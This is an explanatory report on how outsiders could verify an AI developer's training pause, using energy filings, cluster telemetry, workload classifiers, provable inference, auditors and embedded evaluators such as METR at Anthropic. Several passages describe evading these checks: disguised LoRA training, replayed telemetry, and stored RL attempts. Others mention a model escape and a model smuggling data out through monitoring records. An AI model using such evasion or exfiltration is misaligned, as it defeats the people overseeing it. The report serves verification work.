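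The European reports are useful for voluntary disclosure mainly as a check on the utility readings. The confidentiality rule binds the Commission and national governments, so a developer can publish its own filing or show it to an auditor. A year of utility readings, plus any power generated on site, should add up to the total in that filing. A developer that had tampered with six weeks of readings would also have to give the authorities a false annual figure or explain the mismatch. However, the filing that covers a pause in the autumn of 2026 is not due until 15 May 2027.

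## Giving outsiders access to cluster telemetry

A cluster's telemetry can often show what its electricity meter usually can't, which is whether busy chips are training a model or answering customers.

### What a cluster records

The job scheduler assigns accelerators to tasks, and its log records each job's owner, program, start and end times, and number of accelerators. A pretraining run normally appears as one job, or a chain of restarts, that holds tens of thousands of accelerators for weeks. A chatbot also runs for weeks, but as many separate copies of the model, each on perhaps 8 to 100 accelerators. The log is easy to read but also easy to falsify, because the developer's staff name the jobs.

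Each chip also has counters for its power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. These readings depend on what the chip is doing, whatever the job is called. During inference, data passes forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The regular cycle of a training run shows up in these counters too.

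Traffic between machines is the best evidence of a long pretraining run. Suppose the example developer trains a model with a trillion weights on its 80,000 accelerators, as 1,000 copies on 80 accelerators each. After every step, say every 20 seconds, the copies have to combine what they learned into one update. At two bytes per weight, with each copy sending about twice the size of the update, each copy sends

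2 × 2 × 10^12 bytes / 20 seconds = 200 gigabytes per second.

A copy that answers customers at the developer's usual rate produces about 40,000 tokens a second, or 160 kilobytes of text, which is more than a million times less data than a copy in training sends. Inference services also pass working memory between machines, which narrows the gap, but a copy of a chatbot has no reason to exchange updates with a thousand others. If the developer combined training updates only once every 500 steps, which would probably make the model somewhat worse, each training copy would still send 2,500 times as much data as the chatbot's text.

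### Opening the records

The developer first chooses which fields to record. Dean and Larsen want the log for each research job to include its code, its datasets, and pointers to any other jobs or AI agents it started. For inference jobs, they want the log to record which model ran, the number of tokens, and whether the output feeds into training. A developer trying to prove a pause could also record how many accelerators each job linked together and a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights at the start and end. A changed fingerprint would show that a job labeled as inference had altered the model.

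The developer and the outsider then agree on who may query the records, from where, and what they may ask. They should do this before the pause, since negotiations over access could easily take longer than six weeks. Logging every query lets the developer check that nobody is looking for trade secrets, and lets the outsider show which requests the developer refused.

Each machine should sign its records as it makes them, with a secret key stored in its hardware, and link each record to the one before. If r_n is the nth record and H is the function that calculates fingerprints, the machine calculates

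h_n = H(r_n, h_{n−1})

and signs the result. Changing one old record would therefore change every later fingerprint. But a signature protects a record only against later changes. If the record was false to begin with, the machine will have signed a false record.

The outsider needs a copy that the developer can't reach, but it doesn't have to contain any secrets. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, describes a design in which the outsider holds only signed fingerprints while the developer stores the full records. Suppose the example developer has 25,000 machines with eight accelerators each, and every machine sends a 32-byte fingerprint once a minute, even when idle. Six weeks of fingerprints would take about 48 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card, and a machine that stopped reporting would leave an obvious gap.

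Finally, after the developer has handed over the fingerprints, the outsider chooses what to examine. It should sample chip-hours at random rather than jobs. A secret run on 10,000 accelerators might be one of a million jobs, so a random sample of 100 jobs would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. But the same run would use 5% of the fleet's chip-hours, so a random sample of 100 chip-hours would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one from the run.

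The outsider still has to recognize the run when it comes up. One way is to repeat part of the work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes network taps that capture the data passing between machines. The developer would later bring randomly chosen pieces to an isolated set of computers, which would run them again. If the developer had reported training as inference, running the declared model on the declared prompts would not reproduce the captured traffic. The hardware engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot of such a system.

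### Recognizing training from the outside

Yonadav Shavit described an early scheme for checking training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors how those weights were produced. The scheme would rely on these records rather than on outward signs of training.

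Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, suggested that cloud companies could classify their customers' jobs from technical data, using the customers' declarations as a reference. They pointed to classifiers trained on records from an MIT computing cluster, which had distinguished ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Distinguishing training from inference is a different task, and Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, listed as an open question whether anyone could reliably classify jobs as training, inference or neither.

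In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford, Stanford, Harvard and many other institutions examined how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) judged that outsiders could already, or would soon be able to, verify how compute was split between training and inference. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted relies on this distinction. They proposed that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips eventually check it, but expected inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips at first.

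Experiments in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) suggest that training is fairly easy to recognize when nobody is hiding it. Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 different workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip for a total of about 117 GPU-hours. Every second, they took nine standard readings, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic to the host computer. Their program, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, classified half-minute stretches as training or not with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training work as training. Collecting the readings did not noticeably slow the chips, whereas they note that WAVE, an earlier method that relies on much more detailed counters, makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

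Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to beat their own program. They slowed the chips down, mixed training with inference, and imitated cryptocurrency mining. At first, some disguises escaped detection completely. After they trained the program on some disguises, it caught an average of 95% of new ones, excluding those designed with knowledge of how it worked. Its detection rate fell to 43% against the hardest of those, which combined large amounts of inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of training a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, because the chips had to communicate.

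Pretraining a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but these tests used single machines with at most eight. Rahman and Tajdari expected larger runs to remain distinctive because they need so much communication. That seems likely, but nobody has published a test at that scale. Rahman and Tajdari also did not test Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, and they assumed that nobody could tamper with the readings.

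In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) replaced the chip's own readings with a probe that an outsider could own. The probe clamps around the power cables of a single accelerator, an Nvidia H200, and detects changes in current from the magnetic field around the cables. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other tasks. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, when power briefly dips.

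Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, testing each with a classifier trained on the other three. They detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88% under the fourth, diluted LoRA. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised the last figure to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%. If the example developer's large run slowed equally, it would need another 31 million to 182 million chip-hours to do the same training, costing about $63 million to $360 million. The developer would gain $100 million from being believed, so the cheapest disguise would be worth paying for if it worked.

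A classifier may still miss a disguise that nobody has thought of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to avoid this by training a program only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current. The program detected all 188 episodes in which hidden training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

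In the example compute account, 110,000 accelerators run inference during the pause. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, they would set off 12,500 false alarms an hour. An outsider would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands that occur at the same time on machines exchanging data.

Kimpson's method can also fail if the baseline recording is corrupt. When the operator secretly trained a model while the program was learning what permitted work looked like, the program could later accept hidden training without raising an alarm. An outsider should therefore choose what runs during the baseline, for example by sending its own prompts to a model both sides have agreed on.

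### Why reinforcement learning looks like inference

Suppose the example developer gives 20,000 accelerators to RL, with 16,000 making attempts at tasks and 4,000 using the scores to adjust the model. A perfect classifier would label the 16,000 as inference, because they would physically be running inference. Rahman and Tajdari do not list RL among the types of training they tested, and neither do Gargiulo and Kulp.

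Traffic between machines can also help outsiders distinguish RL from serving customers. A copy of a model that serves customers loads its weights once and may keep them for weeks. In RL, the machines making attempts need new weights every time the model changes, perhaps every few minutes. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, each update sends two terabytes to every copy. But if a developer trained only an add-on 1% of the model's size, each update would send 20 gigabytes per copy, which is easier to hide among a service's other traffic.

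A developer could also generate attempts throughout the pause, store them, and train on them afterwards. An outsider would find no training because no weights would change during the pause, but the developer would have done much of the computing for its next round of RL. The log field that records whether an output feeds into training would cover these attempts, but the developer fills in that field itself.

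*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that programs can tell training from inference for now, but warns that this depends on the two remaining physically different. Separating them may also stop being a good way to find dangerous work as developers get more of their models' abilities from computing done while the model runs.

Telemetry could have confirmed some of the 2026 pauses better than others. OpenAI's stop after 20 September covered all training, so any large group of machines exchanging updates would have contradicted it. Anthropic's delay covered one pretraining run while smaller research continued. An outsider could have looked for jobs linking more than, say, 10,000 accelerators, but would have had to ask what each one was.

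The August pauses would have been much harder to confirm. OpenAI's pause depended on whether a model was intended for deployment, and Anthropic's depended on whether a model's practice tasks were high-risk. Measuring the current through a power cable would not reveal either. An outsider would have had to rely on job records that named the model and the environment, and then examine some of those jobs to check the names.

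### Three levels of access

A developer can give outsiders access to its telemetry at three levels: a dashboard the developer runs, a raw feed of signed records, or instruments the outsiders own. The table gives invented odds for a hidden run at a site the developer has listed, assuming that 90% of developers that had really paused would pass at each level.

| Access | What a developer still training must do | Chance that it passes | Likelihood ratio | Outsider's confidence, from 50% |
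|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Edit the charts | 80% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Signed feed | Forge or replay the readings at their source | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| Outsider's instruments | Change how the chips compute | 5% | 18 | 95% |

A dashboard shows the outsider charts on a web page. One engineer could filter a group of machines out of those charts in an afternoon. A dashboard is still useful for choosing what to investigate, and if it updates every minute, it is the quickest way for a rival to learn of a restart that the developer isn't hiding.

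The reliability of the middle level depends on whether the developer can change the readings between the chip and the signature. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that software under the operator's control reads the chip's counters, so a developer can record a week of real inference and replay those readings while it trains. To prevent this, the outsider can send each machine a new random number every minute, which the machine must include in its next signed record. An old recording would have the wrong numbers, but the developer could still replay old readings if its software can combine them with the new number.

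Rahman and Tajdari therefore set three conditions. The monitoring program must read the counters through a path that the operator can't alter, sign the readings with a key rooted in the hardware, and run on a machine that refuses to load a modified version. They say engineers still have to build these components. Until then, a signed feed from the developer's own machines is stronger evidence than a dashboard mainly because a developer that lies has to commit to its false account at once and can't revise it later.

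*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores what telemetry can reveal if the developer may have modified both the chip and the computer around it. It uses timing and memory measurements that vary with how busy the chip is, which could help an outsider detect when a chip reported as idle is in use.

Instruments that the outsider owns don't rely on the developer's software, but somebody has to install and guard them. Putting a probe on each of 200,000 accelerators would be expensive. If only a few had probes, the developer could see which ones and train on the others. To prevent this, an outsider could fit an identical sealed box to every machine and leave most of the boxes empty, or fit probes to whole rooms and tap the network cables leaving them.

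David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concluded in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that these tools were not ready for use in December 2026. A pause agreed then would probably have meant shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. IFP, a US think tank, recommended that government and industry set up hardware testbeds and build a fully verifiable data center, where methods tried on one to eight chips could be tested realistically. A single developer could offer a smaller test site by letting researchers instrument one room of a working cluster.

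### The seismometers of 1986

American scientists once took their own instruments to a Soviet nuclear test site. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing among other things that it could not verify a test ban well enough. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near both countries' main test sites.

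The first American station in Kazakhstan was running by July at Karkaralinsk, roughly 200 kilometers from the Semipalatinsk test site, and two more followed. At that distance and on hard rock, the instruments could detect explosions of well under a kiloton, which stations abroad could miss. Anyone planning a secret test there would have had to account for scientists who owned the equipment and took the recordings home.

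The Soviet side kept the power to make the Americans switch off their instruments when the Soviet Union tested. In December 1986 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on 3 February 1987 and the Soviet Union on 26 February. The NRDC's stations near the test site did not record the Soviet explosion, though seismic stations in other countries did.

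The NRDC's instruments could therefore confirm that the Soviet Union was not testing, but could not be used to study its tests. American experts would have learned a good deal about Soviet weapons from recordings made so close to an explosion. An AI developer might similarly accept probes while its clusters are not training and remove them before it restarts, since the readings could reveal its training methods only during training. This would be reasonable if the developer had to give notice before removing the probes, because an outsider could treat that notice as a sign that training was about to resume.

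A network of foreign seismic stations would have detected any sizable Soviet test even if the scientists at Karkaralinsk had gone home. No distant instrument detects a training run, so switching off the probes on the cluster leaves outsiders with little more than the developer's word. The agreement should therefore say who may switch them off, how much notice they must give, and that the outsider will announce any shutoff the same day.

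### Secrets, customers and attackers

Job records could show rivals the size of a developer's next model, the datasets it uses and its failed experiments. They can also contain customers' data. Dean and Larsen propose keeping inference transcripts, except where a no-retention arrangement covers the customer's data. The chip counters that Rahman and Tajdari used are much less sensitive, since they include no weights, training data or text.

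Instruments that take readings more often can reveal more than intended. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text from how a model routed its work internally. Readings collected for an inspector might therefore be useful to a thief. Taking fewer readings per second reduces the risk. Gargiulo and Kulp measured current 10 million times a second, but their classifier worked almost as well with about 39,000 readings a second. The outsider could build that limit into the probe.

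A monitoring system also gives attackers a new target. Its software runs on every machine, and its feed connects the cluster to the outside. That connection is awkward for OpenAI, which moved its training offline after the September escape. A data diode, which lets data through in only one direction, would stop anyone from using the feed to get in. A model could still try to smuggle information out in the records, so they should be short and fixed in length, with no free text.

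The simplest way for a developer to protect its secrets is to keep the telemetry records on its own premises. The outsider examines them in a secure room, on a computer with no outside connection, and takes away only the answers both sides agreed to release. This needs no new technology, and a developer could offer it immediately. However, an outsider who visits once a week can't give a rival early warning of a restart.

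The developer can also offer aggregated answers. For example, an outsider might ask whether any job linked more than 5,000 accelerators between 25 September and 23 October, and receive only a yes or no. Simple database software can already do this. Enough narrow questions would expose the details, so the two sides should agree on the questions in advance. The outsider also has to know that the answer came from the complete records, which it can check using the fingerprints it already holds.

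Hardware attestation replaces some of this trust in people with trust in the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which uses it to sign a statement of what software it has loaded. An outsider who has inspected that software can check that the cluster is running the same version. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, describes attestation as available now but notes that Nvidia's promised protection for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Cloud customers may find this gap acceptable. It is more serious for a pause, because the developer under suspicion may own the chips and can have engineers work on them in private for months.

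### Proving which model produced an answer

A developer that says it has moved its chips from training to serving customers could support that claim by proving that a finished model produced the answers customers received. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that generates such proofs without disclosing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that these proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

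With FlashProve, the developer first publishes a commitment to the model, a kind of fingerprint that matches only that model's weights and reveals nothing useful about them. Then, for each answer it wants to prove, the developer calculates a proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported tests of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. One H100 chip could prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check. Producing a proof used about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*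 described the best such methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, citing a 2024 result.

The example developer still could not prove every answer. It spends 111 million chip-hours on inference during its pause. If proofs took 72 times as much computation, proving all of it would take about 8 billion chip-hours, 40 times what the whole fleet can supply. But the developer could record a fingerprint of every answer and let the outsider choose one in 10,000 to be proved. Those proofs would take about 800,000 chip-hours, or $1.6 million, if the ratio held for the developer's models.

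These proofs would help outsiders distinguish RL from ordinary inference. The developer could commit to its finished models on the first day of the pause, then prove that randomly chosen answers from every machine it said was doing inference came from those models. Machines generating attempts for an RL run would soon have new weights, which would not match the commitment. However, a developer that stored attempts from an unchanged model and trained on them later would still pass.

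An outsider who can run the model can use checks that need less computation. *TOPLOC* records a compact fingerprint of a model's intermediate results as it produces an answer. In tests, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. But the checker has to repeat part of the calculation with the same weights, so a secret model would have to be checked in a secure room at the developer's site.

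A proof also applies only to the answer it covers, so a machine could produce real answers half of the time and train during the other half. Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that such schemes need additional measures to account for undeclared computation. For instance, an outsider could compare the number of proven and fingerprinted tokens with what the machines can produce at full speed, then check the machines' power use for signs that the remaining capacity was used.

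FlashProve is also too new to rely on alone. The team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. But Pogorelec reported that the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so somebody has to check this by hand. Outsiders can do so because Anthropic published the code. By contrast, noze reported that, as of 12 August, outsiders could not repeat the speed tests run by the maker of Attestable, a rival product.

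## Commissioning an auditor's statement

An auditor's statement lets people who will never see the job logs or power traces rely on someone who has. Before commissioning one, the developer has to settle its exact wording, the period, records and sites it covers, the level of assurance, who picks and pays the auditor, and who may edit the result.

### The sentence, the period and the sites

An auditor can't check the claim "we paused frontier training", because nobody has defined "frontier" or "training". Accountants test a claim against definitions and thresholds that they call criteria, and under their standards, they may not sign a conclusion without suitable criteria. The example developer could publish its criteria before the pause. It might define "training" as any job, or chain of linked jobs, that uses more than 10^24 FLOP and changes a model's weights.

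The August pauses depended on which models OpenAI meant to deploy and which RL environments Anthropic considered "higher-risk". Each company could have given an auditor a list of those models or environments on the first day, so that the auditor would not have to certify intentions.

For a postponed run such as Anthropic's, the auditor has to certify the original plan as well as the delay. The auditor could check the plan against emails, budgets and chip reservations from before the decision to postpone. If the auditor certified only that no run had started, the statement would also be true of a company that had nothing ready to train.

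The statement should give the first and last hour of the pause. The auditor should start work before the pause, to record a baseline of normal activity, and stay until training restarts. Accountants often sign their opinions months after the period they cover, which is too late to be useful to a rival. The auditor could therefore publish a short letter every two weeks during the pause and the full statement afterwards. The auditor should also have the right to announce a restart on the day it finds one.

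The statement should also list the number of accelerators it covers and their sites, and describe how the auditor looked for others. No auditor can prove that a developer has no other cluster, but one working inside the company can search in ways that outsiders can't. The auditor can check bank records for payments to cloud companies, see which clusters the training team's accounts can log in to, and ask engineers in private where they have been running jobs. These searches would probably miss a cluster that a friendly company ran and paid for with its own money.

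### How much assurance to buy

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards accountants use in many countries, distinguishes two levels of assurance in ISAE 3000. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states a positive conclusion, such as "in our opinion, the developer did no training." For limited assurance, the auditor does much less work, often relying on questions to management and comparisons between figures, and concludes only that nothing has come to its attention to suggest that the claim is false.

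A client can instead order agreed-upon procedures under ISRS 4400, another of the board's standards. The client and the accountant agree on a list of checks, and the accountant reports what each one found without drawing any conclusion. For example, the accountant might report that it compared the serial numbers of 500 machines with the ledger and could not find three of them. This can be more useful than limited assurance if the list is good, because readers know exactly what the accountant did. A rival considering its own pause could even help write the list.

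To see how the amount of work matters, suppose an auditor draws chip-hours at random and can recognize training whenever it sees it. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would take up about 3.4% of the example developer's chip-hours over six weeks. The chance that n draws all miss it is

(1 − 0.034)^n.

The auditor would catch the run 58% of the time with 25 draws and 95% of the time with 86. It would need about 870 draws to be 95% sure of catching a run of 10^24 FLOP.

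The two sides therefore have to agree on the smallest run that the auditor should be able to find, a threshold that accountants call materiality. In company accounts, a common rule of thumb is to overlook errors that total less than about 5% of profit. A substantial run could use less than 5% of a developer's compute, so the auditor should set the limit in FLOP rather than as a percentage.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Miles Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposed a scale made for AI companies. Its AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, for audits of AI systems over a limited time, to AAL-4, for continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An audit could include enough work for reasonable assurance and still rank low on this scale if it relied on telemetry from software that the developer controlled. A pause calls for a high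 level, since outsiders mainly want to know whether the developer is lying. But the paper said the field was not yet technically ready for the high levels.

### Two statements about the same pause

Suppose the example developer pauses for six weeks from 19 October 2026. It might commission this statement:

> We read the developer's summary of its computing use for October and November 2026 and discussed it with management. Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the developer did not pause frontier training.

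Or it might commission this one:

> In our opinion, no job or chain of linked jobs above 10^24 FLOP changed the weights of any model on the developer's 200,000 accelerators at the sites in Annex A from 00:00 UTC on 19 October to 24:00 UTC on 29 November 2026. We drew 870 chip-hours at random and examined the original records of each. We searched payments, purchase records and login accounts for accelerators outside Annex A and found 640, all in storage. The developer refused two requests, described in Annex B, and had no power to change this text.

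A developer that was still training could get the first statement by editing a summary and lying in a meeting. It could also argue later that its run was not "frontier" training, or that it had paused for only part of October and November. To get the second statement, it would have to forge original records well enough to pass 870 random checks, or train on accelerators that left no trace in its payments or its engineers' accounts.

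The 640 stray accelerators and two refusals listed in the second statement should make an outsider trust it more, because they show that the auditor looked for problems and was free to report them. A casual reader may still think the statement looks worse for including them.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that 95% of developers that had paused could get the first statement, and so could 80% of those still training. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the statement would raise an outsider's confidence that a developer had paused from 50% to 54%. Perhaps 85% of developers that had paused could get the second statement, because some keep poor records, but only 10% of those still training could. The likelihood ratio is then 8.5, and the outsider's confidence would rise from 50% to 89%.

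### What crypto exchanges certified

Crypto exchanges bought something close to the weak statement in 2022. FTX, then one of the largest exchanges, collapsed that November because it no longer had its customers' deposits. Its competitors hurried to publish "proof of reserves", reports meant to show that they still held their customers' coins. Binance, the largest exchange, had the accounting firm Mazars carry out agreed-upon procedures on its bitcoin holdings as they stood at a single moment on 22 November.

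Mazars gave no opinion on whether Binance was solvent, and its report left out everything the exchange owed besides its customers' bitcoin. Many people still took it for an audit. About a week after the report came out in December, Mazars stopped doing this work for all its crypto clients, citing concern about how the public understood such reports. In March 2023 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, warned investors that proof-of-reserves reports were not audits. It noted that the reports did not cover what an exchange owed, and that the exchange could have borrowed the coins for the day of the count.

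A developer could exploit the same two gaps. If the auditor checks only one day, the developer can stop its training run for that day and resume it the next morning. If the auditor examines only the accelerators the developer owns, the developer can leave out a rented cluster, much as an exchange can leave out its other debts.

Some exchanges did better by letting each customer check that the published total included their balance. They used a Merkle tree, a structure of linked cryptographic fingerprints that lets someone confirm one entry without seeing the rest. A developer could do the same with its ledger of chips, so that each cloud company and chip seller could confirm that the ledger included the chips it had supplied, without learning about the others. A supplier that was helping to hide a cluster would keep quiet, but an honest supplier could notice if the developer left out its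 chips.

### Who picks the auditor and who pays

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose one that will not examine it closely. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured how serious this problem can be. They studied Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where certain polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

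The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent engineers repeat the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' also earned more.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories then cut their pollution.

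If every factory the auditors reported as over the limit really was, they passed 52 of every 59 violators (88%) and every factory that complied. A clean report then had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it was almost no evidence of compliance. If the new system cut the share of violators passed by four-fifths, to about 18%, the ratio would rise to 5.7. For a pause, the same change would raise an outsider's confidence from 53% to 85%.

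The Gujarat auditors were mostly small firms doing cheap, routine work, whereas a large accounting firm has a more valuable reputation to protect. The researchers also made all the changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most. But an auditor hired to check a pause would have the same conflict of interest, and the developer could remove much of it without waiting for a law. It could pay the whole fee to a third party before the pause begins, so that the auditor gets the money whatever it concludes. It could let a university or a government agency draw the auditor from a list of qualified firms. It could also pay a second team to repeat a random tenth of the checks.

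Anthropic has acknowledged the conflict, though its first large contract does not avoid it. In its October post, Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models, including knowledge of how such tests go wrong. They also need independence, which rules out holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. A month earlier, Anthropic had chosen the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate and attack its models and test their safeguards from inside the company. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

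*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is large enough that it could survive losing the contract, but the loss might badly hurt Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work. Accenture also sells clients help with using AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with a leading supplier. For a statement about a pause, this arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one.

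### What METR could see and publish

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 avoided the problem of payment, and it shows what can happen when the developer has a contractual right to remove material from the public report. METR staff were there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, which it used mostly to analyze the data.

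Anthropic gave METR much of the data an auditor would need to check a pause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR, which called the access unprecedented and listed metrics on pretraining and RL and the training compute used in each domain. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

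Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public from the assessment METR published on 5 November. METR could say whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It wrote that it had been able to share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

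Brinsa reported that METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz noted that the redactions covered METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow AI research. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all.

Redactions should do less damage to a statement about a pause than to METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Much of the evidence for that estimate could be read in several ways, so readers needed to see it to judge the estimate. Whether a run of more than 10^24 FLOP took place is a simpler question, and most readers want only the answer. METR has already published one firm conclusion from Anthropic's compute data without releasing the data. According to Brinsa, it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the company's acceleration.

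But a developer with the right to redact anything that isn't public could also remove the details that limit an auditor's conclusion. "We found no training at the sites we examined" means little if the developer has deleted the next sentence, which says that the auditor could examine only 60% of the accelerators. The contract should therefore put some parts of the statement beyond the developer's reach:

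- the certified sentence and its criteria;
- the dates;
- the share of the developer's accelerators that the auditor examined;
- any problem that the auditor could not resolve;
- the number and general subject of the requests that the developer refused.

The developer could still remove the sizes of individual runs, the names of unreleased models and the locations of its sites. Rivals would want this information most, and readers can judge the statement without it.

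An auditor who sees both the private records and the public claim can also catch wording that is accurate but flattering. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reported that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A paused developer could mislead readers in the same way by claiming that "training took less than 5% of our compute" when the true figure was 4.9%.

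METR's examination can't confirm Anthropic's pretraining delay, because its staff finished on 29 October and the delayed run was due to start in November. METR has made no known comment on the delay. The AI Futures Project and commenters on LessWrong discussed it within days of the announcement, but none of them had seen the company's records or confirmed that the run had not started.

### Whether embedded evaluators could vouch for a pause

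Two and a half months before he announced the delay, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a way to check such promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on every frontier developer to take in a permanent team of outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

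There is a strong case for using embedded evaluators to verify a pause. A developer can prepare for a visit, but hiding a large pretraining run for six weeks is much harder when evaluators use the same internal tools as the engineers, eat lunch with them, and can ask any of them what they are working on. Embedded evaluators would also already have access when a pause began, and would know what normal activity looked like.

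Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the six-member team equipment and desks but kept the power to require redactions of some sensitive findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company can't veto publication of the team's conclusions. METR could therefore publish its conclusion about whether a pause was real, but might have to leave out the findings that support it.

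Anthropic also said in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that it plans to have evaluators from several organizations monitor key figures, including how it divides its compute. If the evaluators were already doing this in November, they would have been well placed to notice whether the postponed run had begun, but Anthropic has not said that the monitoring had started by then.

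SE Gyges, who writes the Very Sane AI newsletter, rejected Amodei's proposal soon after it appeared. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered "No" for three main reasons: METR was not independent of Anthropic, it had too few people, and it had no authority that Anthropic could not take away.

On independence, Gyges quoted METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked from a research center that also housed some of those employees. Gyges argued that accountants with such close personal ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR also accepts tokens, which AI companies sell. $10 million of its recent funding came from a RAND Corporation program paid for by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

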